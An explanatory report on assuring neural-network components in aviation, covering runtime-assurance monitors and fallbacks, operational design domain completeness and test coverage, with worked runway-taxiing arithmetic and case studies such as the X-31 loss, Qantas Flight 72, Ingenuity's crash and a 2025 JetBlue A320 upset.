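| Over 18.5 m | Outside the predefined bounds | A wheel has left the runway, and the runtime assurance has failed |

The middle row includes states from which the fallback can no longer keep the aircraft on the runway. If the network is still steering at 13.5 metres on the same heading, the fallback no longer has the 5 metres it needs. All the wheels would stay on the runway for nearly three more seconds, and a monitor that checked only for wheels on the runway would detect no problem during that time.

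The figure of 11.8 metres also assumes that the network keeps the aircraft's heading constant during the reaction second. An untrusted network could instead steer away from the centreline as hard as the fallback can steer back. The heading error would then grow from 10 to nearly 12 degrees, the aircraft would drift 1.9 metres instead of 1.7, and the recovery would take 6.9 metres instead of 5. This lowers the limit to 9.7 metres. The guarantee holds "whatever the input" only with this lower limit, because a misleading input could make the network command anything the steering allows.

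To apply the condition, designers can calculate the recoverable states beforehand and store them, or have the aircraft's computer simulate the fallback's manoeuvre at each step and check that it ends safely. They can also replace the switch with a filter that changes the network's command only as much as safety requires. On the runway, such a filter would allow less and less steering away from the centreline as the margin shrank. Hobbs and colleagues call this active set invariance filtering. With it, the aircraft does not switch abruptly from one controller to another.

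### Ice on the runway

The 5 metres that the fallback needs comes from the grip of the tyres. To straighten out, the aircraft follows an arc, and the sideways distance it uses up is

v² × (1 − cos θ) / a

where v is its speed, θ its heading error and a the sideways acceleration that the fallback can produce. At 10 metres per second and 10 degrees, 0.3 metres per second squared gives about 5 metres. If ice halves the acceleration, the distance doubles to 10 metres and the limit falls from 11.8 to 6.8 metres.

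If nobody thought of ice, the monitor still waits until the aircraft is 11.8 metres from the centreline before switching to the fallback. The aircraft drifts another 1.7 metres during the reaction and 10 metres during the recovery, ending up 23.5 metres from the centreline with its outer wheels 5 metres off the runway. The monitor, the switch and the fallback all work as designed, but the design assumes more friction than there is on ice. Engineers who limit the aircraft this way don't have to anticipate which camera inputs might mislead the network, but they still need a domain model that covers whatever might weaken the fallback.

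This is still a gain, and probably the best argument for the approach. The theory of how a wheeled vehicle moves is well understood, unlike the behaviour of a neural network, so engineers can work from a short list of factors: speed, heading, grip, wind, and the state of the steering and brakes. Someone may still leave a factor off, but a reviewer who knows mechanics can work out what is missing.

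The list is longer for aircraft. In *Towards Run-time Assurance of Advanced Propulsion Algorithms*, Wong, Schierman and colleagues report that in earlier work on flight control and guidance, the boundaries of safe flight depended in complicated ways on many of the aircraft's states and on critical parameters of its dynamics. Such a boundary can't be written as a single number like 11.8 metres.

Engineers could allow for uncertain friction by assuming the worst and setting a permanent limit of 6.8 metres. This would keep the aircraft on an icy runway, but it would also narrow the network's corridor by more than two-fifths on dry days. It would still fail on ice more slippery than the engineers allowed for. Hobbs and colleagues accept that guarantees derived from a model become invalid when the real system differs significantly from it. Their remedy is to build a range of uncertainty into the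 model, but the guarantees then depend on that range being wide enough.

The other remedy is to measure the parameters during operation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a monitor that uses the current parameter values to reconstruct the recoverable region as the system runs. It also keeps several fallback controllers ready and allows the main controller's proposed action if any of them could recover afterwards. With a friction reading, the taxiing aircraft could use 11.8 metres on dry concrete and 6.8 metres on ice. However, the parameter values must hold throughout the recovery, and a reading from under the wheels may be a poor guide to a frozen patch 50 metres ahead. The method also helps only with parameters included at the design stage.

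### What the industry standard asks for

F3269-21 specifies four trusted parts around the untrusted one. An input manager checks that incoming data is valid and consistent, a safety monitor decides which function should be in control, a switch carries out that decision, and one or more recovery functions act as fallbacks. The safety assessment determines the level of assurance these parts need. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, if the job is critical enough to require level A, the highest, the trusted parts need level A evidence but the learned component does not. EASA does not currently accept learned items at levels A or B. This architecture is a way around that restriction, though it doesn't follow that EASA would approve a particular design.

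The standard does not claim to work everywhere. The designer calculates the set of operating points at which some monitor can reliably detect misbehaviour, D_M, and the set at which some fallback can reliably keep the aircraft safe, D_RF. The coverage of the system is the overlap:

D_RTA = D_RF ∩ D_M

For the taxiing aircraft, the designers might prove that the fallback works on dry and wet runways, and that the monitor works wherever satellite navigation is accurate to 3 metres. The coverage is then dry and wet runways with navigation that accurate, which excludes ice and a wet runway during a navigation outage. ASTM states that runtime assurance bounds the aircraft's behaviour only inside the coverage, and it requires the designer to prevent use outside it. Nagarajan and colleagues say that designers can either develop another monitor or fallback for the gaps, or forbid operation there.

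The coverage is itself a domain description, and something has to check during flight that the aircraft is still inside it. This approach therefore also needs a form of ODD monitoring, applied to the monitor and the fallback instead of the network. Barron Associates' *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*, a poster on Schierman's work, makes this dependence explicit by building the safety case from contracts, in which each part of the system guarantees something if certain assumptions hold. The assumptions cover the environment, the operating specifications and the validity of inputs.

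The standard also requires the designer to account for every delay from the first sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and to set a threshold that keeps the aircraft within its bounds. It recommends an acceptable false alarm rate and measures to prevent rapid switching back and forth, and advises against using runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed component. Hobbs and colleagues likewise see runtime assurance as a supplement to confidence in the main controller, not a substitute for it.

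### Tests on runways, in simulated engines and on fighter aircraft

TaxiNet, a learned system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline, is close to the worked example. Engineers at Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, placed such a component inside a runtime-assurance architecture. The company's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) says that the component "may still contain surprises" but that the architecture is meant to keep them from affecting safety. Torens and colleagues report that Darren Cofer and his co-authors demonstrated TaxiNet with monitors that used computer vision and position and inertial sensors to detect large deviations from the centreline. The demonstration is evidence that engineers can build this architecture, but weaker evidence that it keeps the aircraft safe in unanticipated conditions, because Torens and colleagues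 found few details of how the system checked the video used by its vision-based monitor.

At NASA, Yuning He and Johann Schumann worked on a similar camera-based system for an uncrewed aircraft. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* describes their effort to produce the kind of evidence that EASA's objectives call for. Their monitor, R2U2, checks rules written in temporal logic, a notation for describing how things change over time. When performance degrades, the system switches to a different network or to a traditional controller. A rule might require that the aircraft never stay more than 3 metres off the centreline for longer than 2 seconds, so that one noisy reading doesn't trigger a switch.

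Torens and colleagues note that the R2U2 work also covers time of day, blurred images and dirt on the lens, with fixed limits for each. These limits are a partial ODD, whether or not they are called one. The two approaches therefore overlap in practice, because engineers who limit what the aircraft may do still find it useful to list conditions that could degrade the camera's performance.

Wong and colleagues tried runtime assurance on a simulated jet engine. The main controller estimated thrust, which no sensor measures, and regulated it directly. The fallback was a traditional controller. The monitor compared engine values with limits such as a fan speed of 4,200 revolutions per minute and a compressor discharge pressure of 433 pounds per square inch. An engine suits this method because manufacturers know its physical limits well. Even so, the monitored values often exceeded a limit briefly.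 If every such event had switched the engine to the fallback for the rest of the flight, the engine would have been safe but would have lost the benefit of the new controller.

The US Air Force has gone further with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on its F-16 fighters. Hobbs and colleagues recount that in May 2016, when the system had been on the jets for less than two years, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The system levelled the wings, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

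Ground collision avoidance is runtime assurance with a person as the untrusted component. ASTM's standard uses it as an example and treats the pilot as the "unassured function". The system only had to detect that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, not why the pilot had stopped flying, so its designers did not have to list causes such as unconsciousness, disorientation or a misread altimeter.

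One recovery shows that the mechanism works in an aircraft in service, but it does not give a success rate. The result may also not carry over to a neural network, for two reasons. First, trained pilots seldom dive at the ground, so the system seldom has to act, whereas a network that wanders off course might trigger its fallback many times a day. Second, whatever makes a pilot faint does not affect the aircraft's navigation sensors, but glare that misleads a camera-based network may mislead a camera-based monitor at the same time.

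Other uses depend on equally simple measurements. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the German Aerospace Center's design for an unmanned cargo aircraft, which ends the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area, so that it does not fly over a town. At NASA, Ancel (2024) describes a trusted system that supervises an off-the-shelf autopilot. It tracks the risk of lost navigation, a lost radio link, nearby obstacles and loss of control, then selects a manoeuvre from the available flight modes. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance* lists learned taxiing and airborne collision avoidance among the technologies that runtime assurance has helped engineers try out. Collision avoidance requires the monitor to locate the other aircraft, which is harder than locating its own.

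### Hazards that only the learned component can see

The main objection to runtime assurance is that the monitor has to perceive the hazard. In the taxiing example, it needs the aircraft's distance from the centreline. Suppose it takes that distance from the network's own reading of the camera image. The aircraft is 14 metres right of the centreline, but a tar seam has misled the network into placing it only 2 metres right. The monitor compares 2 metres with its limit of 11.8 metres and leaves the network in control. Proving the monitor's code correct would not prevent this failure.

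The same problem can be less obvious. One of the simulated engine's limits was on stall margin, the distance from a dangerous breakdown of airflow through the compressor. No sensor measures this margin directly, so the monitor on a real engine would need an estimate. In that design, the estimator is part of the advanced controller that the monitor supervises.

The reply is to give the monitor different sensors, and it is a good reply for the runway, because a monitor can manage with much poorer data than a controller. To follow the centreline neatly, the network may need to know its position within half a metre. The monitor only has to know whether the aircraft has strayed too far. If its position reading may be wrong by e metres, the limit becomes

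11.8 − e metres on a dry runway, or 6.8 − e on ice.

With a satellite navigation error of up to 3 metres, the limit is 8.8 metres on a dry runway, which leaves the network plenty of room, and 3.8 metres on ice. A source with an error of up to 7 metres is still usable on the dry runway, but not on ice, where the limit falls below zero. If the satellite signal fails, inertial sensors can replace it for a while, but their error grows. If it grew by half a metre every second, the 8.8-metre limit would fall to zero in under 18 seconds, so the aircraft would have to stop before then.

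Maps also help, as long as the hazard stays where it is. Runway edges and hills do not move, so a monitor can compare the aircraft's position with surveyed coordinates and never has to recognise anything in a picture. (A crane put up last week is another matter.)

Different sensors help less when the hazard moves or appears without warning. The drone that looks for people on a landing pad could descend at the right speed and in the right place, with nothing abnormal in its own state, and still land on someone. To prevent this, the monitor would have to determine whether the pad is empty, which is the task the engineers gave to the network because they could not write rules for it. Simplex was effective because checking an answer can be far easier than producing it, as with a sorted list, but checking that a landing pad is empty is as hard as the original task.

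A thermal camera or a radar could provide a second check of the pad. Neither is likely to fail for the same reasons as an ordinary camera, but software still has to decide whether a warm patch is a person or a sunlit drain cover. If that software is learned too, it needs its own ODD, which may also be incomplete. It is also hard to show that the two detectors fail independently. Suppose the camera misses one person in 100 and the thermal detector one in 20. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss one person in 2,000. But if one encounter in 500 happens in conditions where both fail, such as heavy rain on a hot day, both would miss about one person in 400, and most of those misses would come from conditions that perhaps nobody listed.

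The turboprop on approach lies between these cases. Its main hazard is the ground, and the runway's coordinates are on record. With satellite navigation, a monitor could detect that the aircraft was turning towards the solar park without having to recognise solar parks, although on a low approach the fallback would have little time to act. When satellite signals fail, the monitor loses its best independent source of position just when the aircraft depends most on the camera. It might still be able to use a radio landing aid if the airport has one. A radio altimeter would measure the height above the ground but could not show whether that ground is a runway.

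## The case that monitoring cannot carry the safety claim

Input monitoring depends on a list of the conditions that suit the network, and runtime assurance depends on a list of whatever could weaken the monitor and the fallback. People write both lists, and the same people usually choose what the monitor measures. Sceptics conclude that monitoring can reduce the risk but can't be the basis for calling an aircraft safe.

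### How one omission disables two defences

The engineers who built the turboprop's runway detector did not consider what stands beside a runway, so their training images contain no solar parks and the network never learns to ignore them.

The same engineers then design the monitor, and they have no reason to pay for a sensor or write a rule to detect something they consider irrelevant.

Testing doesn't reveal gaps in the engineers' list of operating conditions if they also draw the test conditions from that list. Suppose the monitor catches 99 per cent of the network's dangerous errors in testing, but in service one dangerous error in ten comes from an unlisted condition, and the monitor catches only a tenth of those. It then misses 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9, or about 10 per cent, of dangerous errors in service, ten times the share it missed in testing. Even a monitor that was perfect on listed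 conditions would miss 9 per cent.

A safety claim therefore needs support from something that does not depend on the domain description. One candidate is to limit the component's authority, so that even its worst output does little harm. For example, the autopilot could follow a path from the radio landing aid and let the runway detector shift it by at most 5 metres. If the detector mistakes a solar park 200 metres to one side for the runway, the aircraft moves only 5 metres, whether or not anyone foresaw the mistake. But such limits are most practical where the aircraft has other guidance and needs the detector less. At an airport without a radio aid, there is no path to adjust, and a detector with so little authority is useless.

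The other candidate is an independent means of doing the task, such as a pilot with a clear view of the runway. Its assumptions must also be independent, so a second network trained on the same airports would not count.

One step of the argument is weaker than it sounds, because an omission from the domain description need not disable every monitor. Monitors that check the image or the network may still react by chance. Sceptics can fairly reply that nobody knows how often these monitors would react to unlisted conditions, so a designer can't count on such reactions when arguing that the aircraft is safe.

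### Where the sceptics differ

Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that software involved in accidents has usually done what its requirements specified, but that the requirements were wrong or incomplete. A second channel built to the same requirements doesn't correct those errors. Leveson wants engineers to go beyond adding a monitor or a backup and analyse how the whole system, including its operators and managers, could lose control of a hazard.

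The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, is more concerned with who makes the decisions. In comments to Halldale on EASA's first notice of proposed rules, it said that humans must remain the only decision-makers, and it warned against rules that could be read as giving AI systems even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. It added that a system at the edge of its ODD may stop answering, or may invent an answer without telling the user. On this view, the turboprop's autopilot should not steer by the detector's box at all. The ECA and the international pilots' federation repeated the general position in *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025). Pilots have an obvious interest in that conclusion, though this doesn't make it wrong. Their case doesn't depend on gaps in the domain description, because they reject "black box"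 systems for such uses however complete the description is.

The Federal Aviation Administration takes a more practical approach in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which AIN describes in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024). Slides from the FAA (2024) list the roadmap's principles, which include using existing regulation where possible and introducing AI step by step so that the agency can learn from experience. According to a summary from the International Federation of Airworthiness, the lower-risk uses that should come first include pilot aids that reduce workload and crew sizes, though the ECA would probably not call a smaller crew low-risk. These principles don't imply that monitors fail, but a component that starts in a minor role can encounter an unlisted condition without killing anyone, and the engineers can then add the condition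 to the list.

Philip Koopman, a researcher on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that fixing each problem as it appears may never make a vehicle safe enough if rare events come in too many kinds. For example, two fleets might each meet a surprise once in 1,000 hours. In the first, ten conditions cause all the surprises, and each occurs once in 10,000 hours. After 100,000 hours, the engineers would almost certainly have met and fixed all ten. In the second, 10,000 conditions cause the surprises, and each occurs once in 10 million hours. After 100,000 hours, the engineers would have fixed about 100 of them and lowered the rate of surprises by about 1 per cent.

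The runway detector may be more like the first fleet, because landing at an airport is more orderly than driving through a city, but that is a guess. Koopman also still sees a role for better monitors, since he wants vehicles that can detect when they encounter something unexpected.

Four aviation events help to test these claims. They can show how an omission gets past reviews and protections. All four involved conventional software and no learned component, so they can't show how often a neural network would fail.

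### The X-31: a rule about cloud, but none about ice

On 19 January 1995, ice formed in the tube that measured airspeed on an X-31, an experimental jet built for extreme manoeuvres, near the end of a flight in California. The flight computers used airspeed to adjust the controls for slower flight, and the false reading caused them to send the aircraft into violent oscillations. The pilot ejected before it crashed. Flight International reported that NASA's investigation board named the ice as the root cause.

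The experimental replacement tube lacked the original's heater. Levine recounts in *X-31's loss* that engineers didn't consider this a safety risk. The mission rules in effect defined an operating domain. They forbade flight in cloud or precipitation but did not include icing conditions as a separate parameter, although simulations had shown that ice in the system could cause a loss of control.

The protections had the same gap. Merlin, Bendrick and Holland (2012) say in *Breaking the mishap chain* that safety analysts relied too much on automated systems to alert the pilot to airspeed errors. The aircraft had redundant air-data electronics but no mechanical redundancy, and circuits that read one blocked tube will all give the same wrong reading. The pilot noticed something odd and said he was switching on the heater, but the control room told him only later that the switch did nothing. Staff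 there had also seen that airspeed and altitude didn't match, but not everyone in the room heard about it. The pilot could have selected a different control mode, which might have saved the aircraft.

A better domain model would have helped, and the team already knew enough to write one. That knowledge did not get from the people who ran the simulations to the people who wrote the rules, which fits Leveson's emphasis on the organisation. A second tube of a different type would also have helped, including against blockages that nobody had simulated. The episode is awkward for the ECA, because the skilled pilot in charge lacked the information he needed to act as the independent check.

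### Qantas Flight 72: two spikes, 1.2 seconds apart

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, was cruising at 37,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped, throwing people against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the twelve crew were injured. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) explained the dive in *In-flight upset* (2011).

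The A330 has three units that report the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. If the angle grows too large, the wings lose lift, so the flight computers push the nose down. The computers used the average of units 1 and 2 and compared all three to find errors. If unit 1 or 2 deviated from the others, the computers ignored the new readings and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the next readings as valid.

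On this flight, unit 1 began sending false spikes that it labelled as valid data. The computers filtered out almost all of them, but one spike started the 1.2-second wait and another was present when the wait ended. The second spike read 50.6 degrees, and its average with unit 2's normal reading was 26 degrees. The computers then moved the elevators 10 degrees towards nose-down. The captain pulled back at once, but the aircraft didn't respond for about two seconds. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later. A larger error would have done less harm, because an average above 30 degrees would have put the computers into a mode without one of the two protections that caused the dive.

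This event comes closest of the four to the sceptics' argument. The units' manufacturer had not listed repeated spikes as a possible failure. Airbus's analysts relied partly on such lists when they assessed the flight computers, and testers had no reason to try two spikes exactly 1.2 seconds apart. A range check would not have caught the false angles either, because they were within the permitted range. The case also shows a risk of runtime assurance, because the trusted function caused the dive.

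The ATSB doubts that better requirements alone would have prevented the accident. Airbus had already assumed that the computers could cope with any fault in a single unit, and writing that assumption down would not necessarily have led to more analysis. A requirement about repeated spikes would have worked, but only someone who already knew of the problem would have written it. The ATSB thinks engineers could probably have found the flaw by working through every type of input in each of the algorithm's modes, especially at the transitions between modes. This method is also useful for anyone writing an ODD, because it doesn't require a list of imagined failures.

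Using the middle of three readings, as the A330 did for most measurements, would have been simpler and would have discarded a single wild value whenever it occurred. Airbus averaged the angle-of-attack readings instead because of aerodynamic effects at the sensors' locations.

Limits on authority did work, even though the engineers who set them had not foreseen the spikes. The 10-degree command was close to the largest that the protections could produce. One protection had no effect below 500 feet above the ground, and the other was off when the aircraft was set up for landing. After two dives, the computers would normally have switched to a mode with fewer protections. The ATSB therefore considered it very unlikely that the flaw could have destroyed an aircraft.

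### Ingenuity: a known limit and nowhere to go

Ingenuity, a small NASA helicopter on Mars, measured its motion by tracking pebbles and other ground features with a downward-facing camera. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), engineers designed this system for flat ground with plenty of texture and planned at most five flights. The helicopter flew 72 times in almost three years, and by the end it was flying over steep sand ripples with few features. JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024) describes the ground on that flight as the widest stretch of such terrain the helicopter had crossed.

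On 18 January 2024, Ingenuity climbed to 12 metres, hovered, and began its descent 19 seconds into the flight. About a second later, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground with broken rotor blades. Investigators think navigation errors most likely left it moving sideways too fast at touchdown, so it hit a slope and tipped, although other explanations also fit the data.

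This event is a poor example of an omission from the domain description. The engineers knew what terrain the system needed, and the mission flew the helicopter outside it, which was a reasonable risk with an aircraft that had operated far longer than planned. A count of tracked features is a good monitor, but an alarm at 20 seconds would have left 12 seconds in the air, and JPL describes no second way of measuring sideways speed. The domain model could have helped only before take-off, by ruling out the flight. Protecting the helicopter in the air would have required a different architecture, such as one with a speed sensor that works over bare sand.

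### The A320 upset: a cause still in dispute

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising in smooth air when it pitched down and lost about 100 feet. NTSB Reports' *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025), an unofficial copy of the American investigators' account, lists 22 minor injuries among the 124 people on board.

Airbus blamed a combination of hardware and software in the computers that move the elevators and ailerons. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes the Airbus alert, which describes software version L104 as vulnerable to solar flares. In the worst case, an elevator movement that nobody commanded could overload the aircraft's structure. On 28 November, EASA ordered airlines to modify or replace the affected computers before the next passenger flight, and the FAA issued its own emergency directive the same day. About 545 aircraft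 in the United States needed the change, according to Flying. The replacement was version L103+, whose number suggests it is older. If it is, a software update introduced the weakness, and the conditions the aircraft flew in had not changed.

The investigation is ongoing, and the investigators list the software design only as a possible contributing factor. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigation office BEA, relays early American data indicating that the pitch-down lasted four or five seconds and probably happened as control passed from one computer to another. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports a lawsuit alleging that JetBlue already knew of a recurring fault during such switchovers. The two explanations are compatible, since corrupted data could have prompted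 the switch, but the investigators have not established that it did.

If Airbus is right, the designers presumably assumed that the computer's data would stay intact or that some check would catch any corruption. A better domain model could have corrected that assumption, because the ATSB had warned in its 2011 report that high-energy particles can disturb aircraft electronics and had advised designers to build in protection. If the switchover was to blame, a protective mechanism caused the upset, much as on the Qantas flight, and the remedy would be a smoother handover. In either case, the autopilot provided another layer of protection by staying on and correcting the descent.

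### The defenders' reply

Those who rely on specification and monitoring can point out that engineers found and corrected these faults. Eight days after the Qantas accident, Airbus issued a procedure to switch off a faulty unit. When the same fault appeared on another Qantas A330 that December, the crew cut off the unit's air data within 28 seconds and no dive followed. Airbus then removed the 1.2-second wait and made the computers reject, for the rest of the flight, any unit whose angle-of-attack readings oscillate. It also reviewed the equivalent software on the A320 and A380 and changed its guidance for designers. In the A320 case, the emergency directives came 29 days after the upset.

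The defenders can also object to the choice of cases. Investigators write long reports about dives, but spikes that a filter removes rarely get attention. In September 2006, the unit that later failed on Flight 72 sent false data for half an hour on the same aircraft, with no reported effect on its path. Nobody investigated, because the event looked like a series of nuisance messages. No list of accidents would include this success for the filter, although the event was also a missed warning.

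By the end of 2009, the A330 and the related A340 had flown over 28 million hours, and Flight 72 was the only known case of the flaw causing a dive. That is fewer than 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ events per hour. The ATSB classed the effect as hazardous, for which the limit is about 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the aircraft met its target despite the flaw. One event gives only a rough estimate of the rate, and the true figure could be several times higher. Still, the record shows that a system with an incomplete description can be very safe, and four selected accidents cannot disprove that.

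The reply is strong for conventional software but weaker for a neural network. Airbus could find the 1.2-second wait in its algorithm, remove it, and work out what else the change affected. Engineers can't find the part of a runway detector that mistakes solar panels for a runway. They can retrain the network with added pictures of solar parks, but this may also change its answers on images it used to get right. EASA told Halldale that its proposed rules would not allow learning in service, so each correction would reach the fleet as a controlled update. For each update, engineers would have to show that the new network still handles everything the old one did.

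## How complete a domain description can be made

Before engineers can show that a retrained network still handles every condition its predecessor did, they have to define those conditions. In practice they use the ODD, and they make two claims about it that are easy to confuse. *Coverage* means that the tests reach every part of the declared domain, and *completeness* means that the declared domain includes every condition that affects the component.

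Aviation papers don't always separate completeness from coverage. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, take EASA's requirement of "completeness" to mean that testing has left no safety gaps inside the defined boundaries. That is coverage in the sense used here, because their reading takes the list of parameters as given.

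### Full coverage of a short list

Suppose the engineers behind the turboprop's runway detector split each of its six position and attitude ranges into five bands, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. They test every combination, using pictures from 100 airports, so coverage is 100 per cent, and the detector finds the runway each time. If one airport in 200 has a solar park beside the runway and the engineers picked their airports at random, the chance that none of the 100 has one is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. An approach past the panels has the same six values as an approach the detector has already passed, so it counts as tested. Finer bands wouldn't distinguish the two approaches, because the bands divide only position and attitude.

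Leaving out a parameter also makes full coverage easier to achieve. If the engineers had listed "structures near the runway" as a seventh parameter with five categories, there would be 78,125 combinations, and the same tests would cover 20 per cent of them. A high coverage figure can therefore result from a short parameter list as well as from thorough testing.

### Six kinds of data at take-off

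Much of the vocabulary for missing conditions comes from *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, which Fateh Kaakai and three co-authors wrote as groundwork for the joint SAE and EUROCAE standard. They sort parameters into three groups. Environmental parameters describe conditions outside the aircraft, such as air temperature, wind and dust, or brightness and blur for a camera. Operational parameters describe the flight itself, such as altitude, speed and pitch. System health parameters describe any worn parts, failed sensors or damaged control surfaces the component has to cope with. A team that works through all three groups is less likely to forget a whole kind of condition. For instance, considering system health might have brought up the X-31's unheated airspeed tube.

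Kaakai and colleagues then classify the data a component may encounter. In their example, a network operates during take-off, and its ODD has two parameters, altitude (sea level to 15,000 feet) and speed (zero to Mach 0.4).

| Category | Meaning | Example at take-off |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data in the interior of the domain | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Outlier | Data outside the domain | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft |
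| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
| Corner case | Several parameters at their limits together | Mach 0.4 at sea level |
| Inlier | Data that an error has moved into the domain | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft, with the altitude scaled to 2,000 ft by mistake |
| Novelty | Data inside the domain only because the domain lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air, when temperature is not a parameter |

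The category of an operating condition depends on which component's domain is used. The network belongs to a larger component whose domain extends to 1,300 feet below sea level, and Mach 0.1 at sea level is nominal for that component. Some corners of a domain can't occur. For example, an aircraft standing still at 15,000 feet counts as an outlier because no runway is that high.

The warm-air example works as follows. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number. The network has no temperature input and responds as if the aircraft were flying at Mach 0.225 instead of 0.3. (The numbers exaggerate the effect. At 14,000 feet, air 30°C warmer than standard would lower Mach 0.30 only to about 0.28.)

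Kaakai and colleagues argue that a monitor may be unable to detect novelty in flight, since engineers who could detect the relevant feature would have made it a parameter. This is slightly overstated, because engineers could overlook outside air temperature when writing an ODD even though airliners already measure it. They accept that a check on the network's output may catch the effects of novelty if the output leaves its permitted range. That check would probably miss the problem in the warm-air example, because a response suited to Mach 0.225 would be within that range.

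An ODD can also be too narrow. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 at take-off, so the real domain may need to reach Mach 0.5. Engineers would soon learn of this mistake, because the monitor would keep rejecting normal take-offs. Novelty does not trigger such rejections, and Kaakai and colleagues expect engineers to discover it through testing, ODD reviews or service data, and then to add a parameter or change a range. In 2023 they noted that aviation had no standard process for developing and validating an ODD.

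### Ten billion combinations

Coverage is hard to reach even for the parameters on the list. Ten parameters with ten bands each give ten billion combinations. A simulator that runs a thousand tests a second would need 116 days to try them all. With five more parameters, it would need about 32,000 years. Engineers who have to prove coverage therefore have a reason to keep the list short, which makes the description less likely to be complete.

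Stefani and colleagues reduce the number of parameter combinations in stages. Engineers merge related parameters, work out which ones depend on each other, and remove combinations that can't occur or can't matter. They then divide the remaining ranges into bands, using narrower bands where a small change affects safety more. A combination counts as covered once at least one test falls into it, and full coverage requires covering every remaining combination. A script lists the untested combinations so that engineers can turn them into new simulated scenarios.

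Merging parameters greatly reduces the number of combinations. If the type of rain or snow and its intensity become one parameter with ten bands, ten billion combinations fall to one billion. Merging all ten parameters into five leaves 100,000. But each merged parameter has only ten bands to cover the hundred combinations of the original two, so drizzle and light snow may end up in the same band, and a test in drizzle then counts for light snow as well. Stefani and colleagues suggest temporarily splitting the merged bands again to check that no new dangerous behaviour appears.

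Pairwise coverage is a less demanding target, requiring every band of each parameter to appear with every band of each other parameter in at least one test. According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), EASA anticipates this kind of coverage in its objective LM-16. Ten parameters with ten bands each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations, so there are 4,500 combinations to cover. One test covers 45 of them, and a standard mathematical construction covers them all in 121 tests. These tests would expose the missing dependency between runway width and distance, because at least one would combine the narrowest runway with the greatest distance.

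Pairwise testing misses most combinations of three values. 121 tests can cover at most 14,520 of the 120,000 combinations, or 12 per cent. If the detector fails only when the runway is narrow, far away and lit by a low sun, the engineers will probably miss the failure.

Stefani and colleagues tried a simpler version of their method on VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises a pilot to climb or descend. They merged no parameters and divided each variable into bands of equal width. The system's ODD has five variables: the altitude difference between the two aircraft, the climb rate of each, the time until they are closest, and the previous advice. With 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 bands respectively, these variables give 55,296,000 combinations.

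The team then reduced two variables to a single band each. One was the previous advice, which doesn't describe the positions of the aircraft. The other was the vertical speed of the other aircraft, called the intruder, which flew level in all the simulated encounters. That left 192,000 combinations, of which existing simulation data covered 6,455, or 3.4 per cent. Even if each of those had occurred with all nine kinds of previous advice, the data would have covered only 58,095 of the original 55 million combinations, or 0.1 per cent. Removing the two variables therefore raised the coverage figure at least thirtyfold, with no new tests.

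Stefani and colleagues used physical limits to remove more combinations. The system's own aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, so it can close a gap of 533 feet in 10 seconds. Because a near collision means passing within 100 feet, they could ignore altitude differences above 633 feet at ten seconds before the closest point. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart. This left 76,416 combinations, of which the data covered 2,001, or 2.6 per cent. They had expected a low figure because the earlier simulations had not been designed for coverage.

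The altitude limit holds if the intruder flies level. If the intruder can climb or descend just as fast, the limit rises to 1,167 feet, so an altitude difference of 1,000 feet becomes dangerous. Stefani and colleagues explain how to adjust the calculation for this. But if nobody had thought of a climbing intruder, the proof that 1,000 feet is harmless would have looked just as convincing.

Removing the encounters in which the aircraft move apart is harder to justify, because a wrong instruction could turn the aircraft back towards the intruder, and the tests are meant to find such instructions. The authors also acknowledge that covering a combination shows only that it was tested, not that the system behaved correctly.

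*Coverage-Driven Verification* adds a check on whether each value occurs in the data as often as it should. Engineers take the target frequencies from real operations if they can, and otherwise from simulation, a physical assumption or expert opinion. They then compare target and data with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P × ln(P / Q)

P is a band's share of the target, Q is its share of the data, and D is zero when the two match perfectly. The proposed range for a good match is 0.05 to 0.15. Suppose haze makes up 1 per cent of the target and none of the data. The method gives an empty band a nominal share of one in a million, so D is 0.99 × ln 0.99 + 0.01 × ln 10,000, or about 0.08. The data would count as good even though they contain no haze. The next step, a search for empty combinations, would find that gap, provided that haze is on the list of parameters. Neither check looks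 for parameters missing from the list.

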